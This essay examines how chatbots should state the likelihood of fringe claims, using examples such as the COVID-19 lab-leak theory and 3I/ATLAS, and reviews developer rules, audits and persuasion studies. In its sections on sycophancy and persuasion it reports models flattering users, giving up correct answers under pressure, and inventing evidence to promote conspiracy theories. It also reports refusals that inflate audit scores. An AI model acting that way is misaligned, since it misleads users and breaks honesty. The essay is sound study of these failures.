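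Descriptions of the COVID-19 lab-leak theory changed in 2021. In March, a joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover were both still viable explanations. President Biden ordered an intelligence review, and Facebook stopped removing posts that said the virus was man-made. The *Washington Post* removed the word "debunked" from earlier coverage, explaining that nobody had determined the virus's origin, then or since.

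Little of that change came from new evidence for an accident. Suppose a virologist gave a laboratory accident a 15% chance in both 2020 and 2021. If she called the idea "debunked" in 2020, her estimate was reasonable but her wording overstated her confidence that the idea was false. Suppose a colleague gave it 0.1% because the genome looked natural. His estimate was too low, since the genome couldn't rule out an accident with an unmodified virus, and more careful wording wouldn't have corrected it. Learning where the virus came from wouldn't show which mistake someone had made.

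There are some signs of overstatement. Messages made public in 2023 show that in April 2020, after his paper came out, Andersen was still unsure whether the virus had been grown in a laboratory. He has defended the paper, saying that he and his co-authors changed their minds as evidence came in, as scientists should. In 2021 *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure of interests by Peter Daszak, who had helped organise the February statement and whose organisation had funded work at the Wuhan institute. Counting the 27 signatures as 27 independent opinions would have given them too much weight.

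Official bodies have since reached different conclusions:

| Body and date | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies, 2021 | Infected animal | Low |
| FBI, 2021 | Laboratory | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy, 2023 | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA, January 2025 | Laboratory | Low |
| WHO advisory group, June 2025 | Animal | Not conclusive |

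The WHO group said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it needed. The American agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

In intelligence reports, "low confidence" describes the quality of the information behind a judgement, so the CIA's statement means that it thinks a laboratory origin is more likely than not, based on weak evidence. A chatbot that wrote "the CIA has low confidence in the lab-leak theory" would give the impression that the CIA thinks the theory is unlikely.

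Scientists who study the question lean the other way. Two 2022 papers in *Science* argued that the pandemic began at the market, partly because the earliest known cases lived close to it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists for a 2024 report. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident 21%, which makes an accident unlikely but not a fringe idea. A fair short answer would be that nobody has established the origin, that most specialists favour an animal source, and that intelligence agencies are divided and mostly unsure.

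### Outsiders who were right

People who defend a fringe claim often point to outsiders who turned out to be right after experts rejected them. A favourite example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who argued in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Many doctors doubted them, but they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

Few people keep count of the outsiders who were wrong, but mathematics has some records. In 1908 an academy in Göttingen offered 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and 621 attempts arrived within the first year, none of them correct. Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, won the prize in 1997. The mathematician Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of 116 claimed solutions to another famous problem, P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. On his list, 61 claims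 gave the answer yes and 49 gave the answer no. Whichever answer is right, at least 49 of the claims are wrong, and mathematicians have accepted none of the 116.

These counts can't serve as a base rate for medicine or archaeology, where claims are harder to check and an outsider may be a trained researcher from a neighbouring field. But they show that rejection by experts isn't evidence for a claim, because experts reject nearly all the wrong outsiders as well as the right ones.

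Unlike most rejected outsiders, Marshall and Warren had evidence that other doctors could check, including bacteria from patients' stomachs. Suppose 1 in 500 rejected claims is true, and that other researchers can reproduce the key result for half of the true ones but only 1% of the false ones. A reproducible result then has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the claim's probability from 0.2% to about 9%. The claim is still unlikely to be true, but it is well worth investigating. An answer should therefore mention the evidence for a rejected claim and whether anyone has reproduced it, but it needn't add that Galileo was rejected too.

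### 3I/ATLAS and one prominent scientist

On 1 July 2025, a telescope in Chile detected an object moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it. The object, named 3I/ATLAS, is the third known to have entered the solar system from outside. Within weeks, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb and two co-authors published a paper on whether it might be alien technology.

Much of Loeb's case is a list of odd features. For example, the object travelled within 5 degrees of the plane in which the Earth orbits the Sun, but in the opposite direction to the planets. If such objects arrive from random directions, the chance of this is (1 − cos 5°) ÷ 2, or about 0.2%. But Loeb calculated that chance after seeing the path, which raises the same problem as the 60 blood tests. A path close to the same plane but in the planets' direction would have been just as rare, and so would one almost exactly at right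 angles to that plane.

Telescopes showed the object releasing gas and dust, as comets do. NASA officials said at a press conference in November 2025 that it was a comet, and a radio search in December found no artificial signals. Some of its features were unusual, but astronomers had previously seen only one clear comet from another star, so they had little idea what was normal for one. An unusual comet is a much more likely explanation than a spacecraft.

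A chatbot that said "scientists disagree about whether 3I/ATLAS is a comet or a spacecraft" would misrepresent Loeb as well as other scientists, because the July paper called a natural object by far the most likely outcome. Loeb later rated 3I/ATLAS 4 on his scale from 0 (natural) to 10 (technological).

Loeb's position at Harvard is a good reason to check his calculations, but it doesn't mean that a large minority of astronomers share his view. He had already suggested in 2018 that 'Oumuamua, the first known interstellar object, might be artificial. If a scientist tends to raise this possibility whenever an object looks odd, his raising it again is only weak evidence that the new object is artificial.

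One well-known supporter and a few colleagues are a tiny minority by Wales's test, so an answer to "What is 3I/ATLAS?" could leave the idea out. The evidence alone doesn't justify mentioning it, but it received so much publicity that many users will have heard it. The answer should therefore include one sentence saying that the evidence points to a comet, which would save those users a second question.

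### The verdict and the word count

A chatbot answers one person who has chosen the subject, whereas a newspaper article or encyclopedia entry has to serve every reader. Somebody who asks "What are Loeb's arguments about 3I/ATLAS?" wants to read about those arguments, and an answer with 20 words on them and 280 on ordinary comets would be a form of dismissal.

An answer has to state how likely a claim is, because the number of words it spends on the claim can't show this. If a view has a 0.1% chance of being right, its proportional share of a 300-word answer is less than a third of a word. Dividing the words by expert support gives much the same result for any fringe claim. A chatbot could spend 250 words on Loeb's reasoning and still make the probability clear by writing "It is almost certainly a comet, and the chance that it is artificial is far below 1%."

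How much an answer says about an unlikely view should depend on the question. A chatbot should give very different answers to a user who asks for the best case that an object is a spacecraft, one who asks why astronomers reject that idea, and one who asks what the object is, but all three answers should state the same probability. If the probability rises when the user sounds hopeful, the chatbot is agreeing with the user instead of reporting an estimate.

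A correct verdict may not be enough to offset a long account of the unlikely view. Koehler's participants saw exact numbers, yet two short comments still changed their impression of the experts. None of them read several paragraphs on a minority view they had asked about, so the size of the effect in a chat is unknown. Rebuttals had a large effect in Schmid and colleagues' experiments, which suggests answering each argument where it appears as a precaution. For instance, after saying that the path lies close to the planets' plane, the chatbot can add that Loeb chose this feature after seeing the path. This gives the user the whole argument and the information needed to judge it.

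Stating how unlikely a view is matters more in a long conversation. If a user asks ten questions about Loeb's ideas, every answer may be accurate, but nearly everything the user reads will be about one side. In Koehler's third film experiment, people who saw opposing excerpts for film after film came to think that critics disagreed more in general. A chatbot can repeat its estimate when a question bears on it, such as what a new observation means, but repeating it in all ten answers would turn it into a disclaimer.

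### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

These rules assume the question has a factual answer. Boykoff and Boykoff also classified newspaper coverage of what to do about global warming. They found that 78% of 367 stories gave roughly equal attention to approaches ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They called this biased too, because scientists broadly agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary.

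Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science had a false-balance problem, but objects that the paper confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. The objection is strong. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a policy would prevent, but how much people today should give up for people in 2100 depends partly on values, on which climate scientists have no special authority. If 97% of them favour a tax, that is better evidence of what they want than of what everyone else should want.

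Most policy questions involve disputes about both facts and values, so an answer has to separate them. For example, whether governments should restrict research on dangerous viruses depends partly on how often laboratories have accidents and what the research has achieved. A chatbot should weigh the evidence on both. The decision also depends on how much risk people should accept in return for new treatments. A chatbot can describe the main positions on that question at similar length without creating false balance, because those positions are judgments about values and don't have probabilities to misrepresent.

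Experts' disagreements can also mix facts with values. In Koehler's economics experiment, 86% of the panel agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off overall, and 4% disagreed. One dissenter commented that it was "probably a good policy, but some people will lose", and objected that efficiency is not the same as welfare. That economist may have expected the same effects as the majority but cared more about who would bear the cost. If so, a chatbot that said the 4% doubted the economics would misreport that economist's objection, which was about fairness.

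## What developers ask of chatbots and what chatbots do with fringe claims

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish long documents describing how their models should behave. Both want their models to be honest about uncertainty and fair to different views. These aims can conflict when a user asks about a fringe claim, because an answer that presents every view fairly may make a weak one look strong.

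### The published rules

Anthropic published its current rules for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), on 21 January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people as a form of dishonesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

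A chatbot that followed these rules in the spring of 2020 could have said there was a 15% chance that a laboratory accident started the pandemic, even though prominent scientists were calling the idea a conspiracy theory. The rules also apply to false balance, because Anthropic forbids Claude from creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

In other parts of the document, Anthropic says it wants Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions, and to try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn this default off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

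OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it has revised several times since May 2024. The first version included a sample conversation with a user who insisted that the Earth is flat. OpenAI recommended that the chatbot answer the user's second message by saying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it wasn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI later dropped that approach. In the February 2025 version, it instructed the model to explain how well supported each view is and to give most attention to those with strong evidence, which is close to Wikipedia's due-weight rule.

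That version also ranked its rules by how easily others could override them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, says the rules on objectivity and against sycophancy were "user-level", while "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. His *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* explains that a user has to override a user-level rule explicitly, but context alone can be enough to override a guideline.

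The guideline on uncertainty ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order makes sense for a question like Kalai's birthday, where the model either knows the date or doesn't. But applied literally to the thylacine, it would, like right-or-wrong grading, favour a flat "No" over an answer that mentioned a 1% chance of survival, though OpenAI probably didn't intend this. The 2025 version also told the model to give percentages only if the user asked for them, so most people who asked about the thylacine would have received a phrase rather than a number.

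OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) reported that the August version of its Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The latest version, which OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be transparent about what they do and don't know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that style should suit each user, but kept objectivity as one of the firmer rules. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

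Governments have also begun to set rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. These models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts, obtain documentation from vendors, and give users a way to report bad answers. The order applies only to federal purchases, but it could affect other customers if large developers prefer to train one model for everyone.

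### Cases the rules leave open

None of these documents specifies how much disagreement amounts to a lack of consensus. The origin of COVID-19 clearly qualifies, since the scientists in the 2024 survey gave a research accident an average chance of 21%, and the idea that 3I/ATLAS is a spacecraft clearly doesn't. If 5% of the relevant experts accept a claim, one developer could present it as a minority position within a live debate and another as a fringe claim, and both could say they had followed the rules. Anthropic accepts some unpredictability of this kind because it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, which can give poor results in situations nobody foresaw.

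A chatbot that is permitted to disagree with official bodies can also mislead users by disagreeing too confidently. Suppose these bodies make 1,000 statements, of which 30 are wrong, and a chatbot finds reasons to doubt 100 of them, including 20 of the wrong ones. Its doubts are useful, because 20% of the statements it doubts are wrong, compared with 3% overall. But if it tells users that the official body is wrong in all 100 cases, it will mislead them 80 times. A calibrated chatbot would say in each case that the official body is probably right but has about a 20% chance of being wrong.

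Questions that assume an unlikely claim cause a similar problem. A user who asks "Where do the last thylacines live?" assumes something almost certainly false, and a chatbot can correct it. A user who asks "Which laboratory did COVID-19 escape from?" assumes something that specialists consider unlikely but quite possible. A chatbot would be dismissive if it corrected this premise as false, and it would treat the escape as fact if it named a laboratory without comment. It has to begin by saying how likely the premise is, which takes a different skill from spotting falsehoods.

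Some questions are about what a belief system involves rather than whether it is true. Anthropic's example is a user who asks Claude what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice of tarot, and the user can still ask whether tarot works. By the same logic, a chatbot can describe what Bigfoot enthusiasts think the animal eats. Anthropic advises more care with alternative medicine because people could come to harm. A user who asks what a homeopath would give for asthma may be curious or may be about to stop using an inhaler, and the chatbot can't tell which from the question alone.

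Worked examples could help with such cases, but thezvi complains that many of the new ones in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so are of little use for difficult cases. In one, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer describes what supporters and critics say, and the bad one adopts the Democrats' view without being asked. The example shows how to avoid political slant in a dispute that is largely about values, but not how to answer a user who has said that they distrust vaccines and then asks whether one of them causes a rare disease.

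Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always follow the written rules. OpenAI has its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, but outsiders have done most of the published work on how chatbots answer questions about fringe claims.

### Audits of false claims

Katherine FitzGerald and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology ran one of the most direct tests of false balance. In late 2024 they asked seven systems about nine conspiracy theories, as a casually curious person might. The systems were two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity, and xAI's Grok in its default and "fun" modes. Some of the theories were old, such as the claim that the CIA killed President Kennedy, and others concerned recent news.

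The researchers found a lot of "bothsidesing", their term for presenting conspiracy theories alongside accurate information as if the two were comparable. Every system did this with the Kennedy assassination. The systems were much firmer about theories with a racist or antisemitic element, such as the "Great Replacement", and Gemini refused to discuss some of the political ones. This pattern suggests that developers focused most on the theories that seemed most harmful or embarrassing, rather than on the evidence for each. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results describe only past systems.

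The Kennedy case also shows how hard it can be to code such answers. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that a conspiracy had probably killed Kennedy. It relied heavily on a sound recording that seemed to include a shot from a second gunman, but a panel of scientists rejected that evidence in 1982. The committee also concluded that the CIA was not involved. A good answer could mention all of this and still call CIA involvement very unlikely. A coding rule that penalised every mention of a possible conspiracy would score that answer below one that simply dismissed the idea.

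An audit in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues (2026), used a wider definition of failure. In February 2025 they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They wrote the questions, which covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly.

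Answers in that audit could fail for false balance or for other reasons, so 49.6% is not the rate of false balance alone. The figure also doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get bad answers, since most people don't write questions designed to mislead a chatbot. The models tested are also out of date.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeated the same kind of test over time. It takes ten false claims that are circulating online and asks ten chatbots about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from somebody who wants to spread it. Its results for August 2024 and August 2025 were:

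| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

The share of responses that repeated a falsehood nearly doubled, but the share that corrected one also rose, because the chatbots refused to answer far less often. Among responses that gave an answer, the share that repeated the claim rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. That is a smaller decline in accuracy than the first row alone suggests, although the second row alone would suggest an improvement.

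In August 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked chatbots 30 questions based on falsehoods that governments had spread. Tests like this can show whether propaganda gets into chatbots' answers. But since the claims are all false, a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score.

### A study that looked for false balance and didn't find it

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether language models become less firm about established science when a user expresses doubt. The tests covered three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and three subjects on which scientists strongly agree: climate change, the safety of vaccines, and evolution. Some questions asked about an established fact, such as the main cause of recent warming. Others stated a common myth as the user's opinion, which the model should correct.

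Each question appeared with four user attitudes: neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical. Cheon used the concerned version to check whether the models were responding to scepticism in particular or to any user with strong feelings. He also varied the wording and framing of each question. He reports 135,000 responses, but his breakdown (three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions) multiplies to 202,500.

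Another model first scored the answers from 0 to 3 for false balance and for accuracy about the scientific consensus. Whatever the user's attitude, the false-balance scores stayed close to zero and the accuracy scores close to the maximum. This scale was too coarse to show small changes, so Cheon then measured how often the answers asserted the consensus, hedged, or used constructions typical of false balance.

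The models kept asserting the consensus on climate change when users were sceptical. Llama used almost three times as much consensus language with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones (0.185 compared with 0.066 on Cheon's measure), while its use of hedges and false balance hardly changed. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more but in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers stayed almost the same. Users' concern without scepticism had almost no effect on any of the models. A judge compared pairs of Llama's answers to the same question and rated the one written for the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

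Cheon also used probes, like those other researchers have used to look for beliefs, to detect from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The probe often failed on Mistral, so Cheon concludes that the model's steadiness was accidental. In longer conversations, the user became more sceptical over five turns and ended with openly conspiratorial remarks.

| Model | Change in consensus language, one question | Change in assertiveness, first to fifth turn | Probe accuracy |
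|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.119 | −0.09 | 100% |
| Qwen | +0.054 | −0.22 | 100% |
| Mistral | +0.002 | +0.17 | 72% |

The first two columns of numbers use different scales, so only their signs can be compared. Mistral's assertiveness seemed unaffected by scepticism in a single question but rose as the pressure increased, while Qwen became somewhat less assertive. Llama's average change was small because it became less assertive about facts (−0.38) but more assertive when correcting myths (+0.50). Cheon cautions that the longer conversations used only a modest number of questions. His evidence about the cause is even weaker, because replacing part of Llama's internal activity with activity from a neutral conversation had no statistically significant effect on its answers.

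The results also varied by subject. When faced with a strong sceptic, Llama corrected climate myths more firmly (+0.133) but vaccine myths less firmly (−0.050). Cheon's overall score for retreat adds hedging to false balance and subtracts consensus language. With each step up in scepticism, Llama's score fell by 0.046 for climate change but rose by about 0.005 for vaccines (−0.046 + 0.051). Llama therefore became firmer with more sceptical users on climate change but not on vaccines, where a user might act on the answer.

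### Why the findings differ

FitzGerald and colleagues found a lot of false balance, while Cheon found little. Both studies used models from roughly the same period, so the difference may have more to do with the type of system. Most of the systems FitzGerald and colleagues tested were commercial products, and some searched the web. If a chatbot builds its answer from search results, a page about a conspiracy theory can supply half of the material. Cheon's models worked only from their training and the user's words. He says it is unknown whether his findings apply to the largest models.

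The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference in how firmly chatbots respond. Textbooks and scientific bodies have stated the consensus on climate change, vaccines and evolution thousands of times in similar words, so a model can easily reproduce it. The Kennedy assassination has an official explanation, but decades of books dispute it, and recent news events have had little time to acquire a consensus at all. A chatbot could be firm about evolution and vague about Kennedy for this reason alone. Most fringe claims that users ask about also lack a widely repeated consensus, because few experts have published statements on subjects such as lake monsters.

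The two studies also measured different things. FitzGerald and colleagues looked at whether an answer presented both sides, while Cheon mainly measured whether answers changed when the user was sceptical. A chatbot that gave every user false balance would show little change on Cheon's measure. His 0-to-3 scores suggest that his models weren't doing this, but the judge that gave those scores missed changes that the word counts picked up. The word counts could also miss false balance, because an answer that states the scientific consensus in one paragraph and lists the sceptics' arguments in the next contains plenty of consensus language and might contain none of the phrases that mark false balance. Koehler's experiments showed that such an arrangement can mislead people even when they know the exact numbers.

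The health audit uses a third definition, in which false balance is one fault among several. Without a common definition, none of these studies can show whether chatbots in general are prone to false balance. A better test would put both sets of questions to the same current chatbots and have the same people code all the answers. Until then, the evidence supports at most that older chatbots often gave false balance to famous conspiracy theories, and that some small models rarely did so on subjects with a well-publicised consensus.

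### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe, can also make an unlikely claim sound too probable. Unlike a habit of presenting two sides to everybody, it depends on the user. A sycophantic chatbot may give a calibrated answer to someone who asks neutrally but overstate the probability to an enthusiast. The table shows how five imaginary chatbots might answer when the right probability for a claim is 1%.

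| Chatbot | Neutral user | User who believes the claim | User who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Falsely balanced | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Dismissive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sycophantic | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Contrary | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |

The last two chatbots would get a perfect score on an audit that used only neutral questions. The contrary one is an extreme version of what Cheon found in Llama, which asserted the consensus more strongly when the user doubted it. That may be better than giving in, and explaining the evidence at greater length to a doubter can be justified, as long as the probability stays the same.

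Bayes' rule can measure how badly a user's attitude has misled a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that moves from 1% to 10% because the user is enthusiastic has gone from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 1 to 9, an 11-fold increase. It has treated the user's enthusiasm as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, as though believers were 11 times more common when a claim of this kind is true than when it is false. A user's experience can be evidence. "I saw a striped animal with a stiff tail last night" should raise the probability of a living thylacine a little, but "I've always felt they're still out there" should not change it.

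Early models were highly sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that when a user suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by up to 27%. It also found that when users said they didn't think a correct answer was right and asked whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

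These findings are old, and both companies now have rules against such behaviour. But evidence on simple factual questions may not apply to fringe claims, where a chatbot can be sycophantic without stating anything false. If a user hopes that the thylacine survives, the chatbot can describe Naarding's sighting in detail and mention the camera traps in half a sentence. If the user thinks the idea is ridiculous, it can do the reverse. Both answers might give a probability of 1%, so an audit also has to compare which evidence they include and how much space they give it.

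Long conversations increase the pressure. Cheon cites earlier work in which models gave up their first position after repeated objections. Such objections may supply a good deal of evidence if each contains a new argument, but they supply none if the user just writes "Are you sure?" five times. Researchers could test whether a chatbot responds to this difference by running the same conversation twice, once with bare objections and once with arguments of known strength, and checking that only the arguments change its estimate.

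### How an audit could detect dismissal

Audits made up entirely of false claims can't detect dismissal. Suppose an audit has 100 strange-sounding claims, of which 80 are false and 20 are true. Chatbot A rejects all 100, while chatbot B accepts a few false claims and rejects a few true ones.

| Result | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected (out of 80) | 80 | 74 |
| True claims accepted (out of 20) | 0 | 16 |
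| Score on the false claims alone | 100% | 92.5% |
| Score on all 100 claims | 80% | 90% |

An audit that used only the false claims would rank the wrong chatbot first. If developers trained their models to do well on such audits, the models would learn to reject anything that sounds odd.

Auditors need to choose true claims with care. American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease, and the CIA gave people LSD without their knowledge, but these cases are so famous that a chatbot can recognise them without weighing any evidence. Auditors could use less familiar or more recent cases, or invent case files, as Potash did.

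A test that uses only true and false claims still leaves out unlikely but open ones, which are the most likely to be dismissed. For these, auditors need a range of reasonable probabilities instead of a single right answer. They could ask a group of specialists for estimates and use the range that contains the middle 80% of them. An answer below the range would count as dismissal and one above it as inflation. With the thylacine range of 0.1% to 2.5%, "about 1%" would pass, "there is no chance" would count as dismissal, and "about 10%" would count as inflation, at four times the top of the range.

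Many answers contain no number, so auditors would have to get one another way. They could easily ask the chatbot for its probability afterwards, but that number may not match what the original answer conveyed. A better method is to show the answer to a group of readers and ask them what probability it implies. If the chatbot states 1% when asked, and that is about right, but readers take its answer to mean zero, the wording was dismissive. If both numbers are too low, the problem is the chatbot's estimate.

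An auditor can also detect dismissal by checking whether a chatbot responds to evidence. In the sonar example, the lake animal had a probability of about 0.02% after one echo. A second, independent echo with the same likelihood ratio of 20 should raise it to about 0.4%. An auditor could describe both surveys to a chatbot and ask for a probability after each. "Very unlikely" would fairly describe both, but the second probability should be about 20 times the first. A chatbot that answers zero both times has ruled the animal out.

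Refusals need their own category. They can be a form of dismissal, but a chatbot that declines to discuss an election has usually not judged the claim, and the user learns nothing about how likely the claim is. NewsGuard counts non-answers separately. If it had counted them as successes, the chatbots it tested in August 2024 would have scored 82%, although they corrected the false claim only 51% of the time.

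## How chatbot answers change belief in unlikely claims

How much an accurate answer helps readers, or a misleading one harms them, depends on whether they believe it. Researchers studying how chatbots change beliefs have mostly used conspiracy theories, which many people believe firmly despite strong evidence against them. Their usual method comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024).

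### A conversation about the person's own reasons

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had their description and instructions to talk them out of the theory. Others discussed an unrelated subject with the chatbot. Everyone rated their belief again afterwards.

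Because the chatbot had each person's own reasons, it could answer them directly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand give an example in *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a magazine article about the study. People who think the 9/11 attacks were an inside job often say that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agrees, but adds that burning jet fuel can weaken steel by more than half, which is enough to bring down a tower. The fact that jet fuel can't melt steel is therefore about equally probable whether or not the attacks were an inside job, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

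The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average and reduced belief by about 20%, so a person who began at 80 would typically end at about 64. The reduction remained two months later. About a quarter of the participants said they no longer believed the theory, but most still did, as Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* pointed out. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false.

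*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its published analysis applied the screening rules differently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The immediate effect therefore looks secure, but there is less evidence that it lasts, because only the smaller of the two original experiments, with 748 people, included follow-ups.

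### Why the conversations work

The effect doesn't depend on people seeing machines as impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert, and found no significant difference in the effect. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* used a similar design with a Claude model and concluded that people changed their minds despite seeing the chatbot as an AI. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation, with 1,297 participants, and found that the effect persisted in most of them.

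But people can also lose confidence in a theory without hearing any evidence against it. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that asked believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their conspiracy theories. The believers' conviction weakened, but so did that of people who reflected without a chatbot. If a theory is false, such reflection brings people closer to the truth, but they don't learn from it how likely the theory is. The same exercise might also weaken a well-supported belief.

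### Arguing for a theory as well as against it

A chatbot that can talk people out of a false claim may also talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Everyone who took part had named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with their belief in it between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory. In experiments 1, 2 and 4, the model was allowed to invent evidence. In experiment 3, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

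The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100. The last column gives the share of the model's supporting claims that an automated fact-check rated false when the model argued for the theory.

| Experiment and model | Argued for | Argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
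| 3. GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4. Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the models were about as persuasive when arguing for the theory as when arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards made no difference, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them. More frequent false claims didn't clearly make a model more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro made false claims about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but raised belief less, although the two models differ in many other ways.

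The case against a theory produced more large changes in belief. In experiment 1, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while the case for a theory moved 7% that far.

One participant in experiment 2 began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the first. This change was extreme, but everyone who heard the case for a theory received a correction, and on average it left them less convinced than they had been at the start (by 5.8 points in experiment 1 and 3.2 in experiment 2). The corrections came immediately, and participants had just read that the first chatbot might have used false information, a warning that people who get misleading answers at home usually don't receive.

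In experiment 1, people who heard the chatbot's misleading case for a theory rated its arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against did (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5). They also said they had learned more new information (6.15 vs. 5.14 out of 10) and found the chatbot more collaborative, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 for the other group. The paper's findings on these ratings are inconsistent, since its pooled analysis of all four experiments shows higher ratings for chatbots that argued against the theory. Even so, trust rose among people who had just heard a series of false claims, so it is a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy.

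### What an instruction to be accurate changes

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success in promoting theories by about two thirds and barely affected its success in arguing against them. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't try to promote the theory. It often presented accurate facts instead and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these cases fell by 14.4 points.

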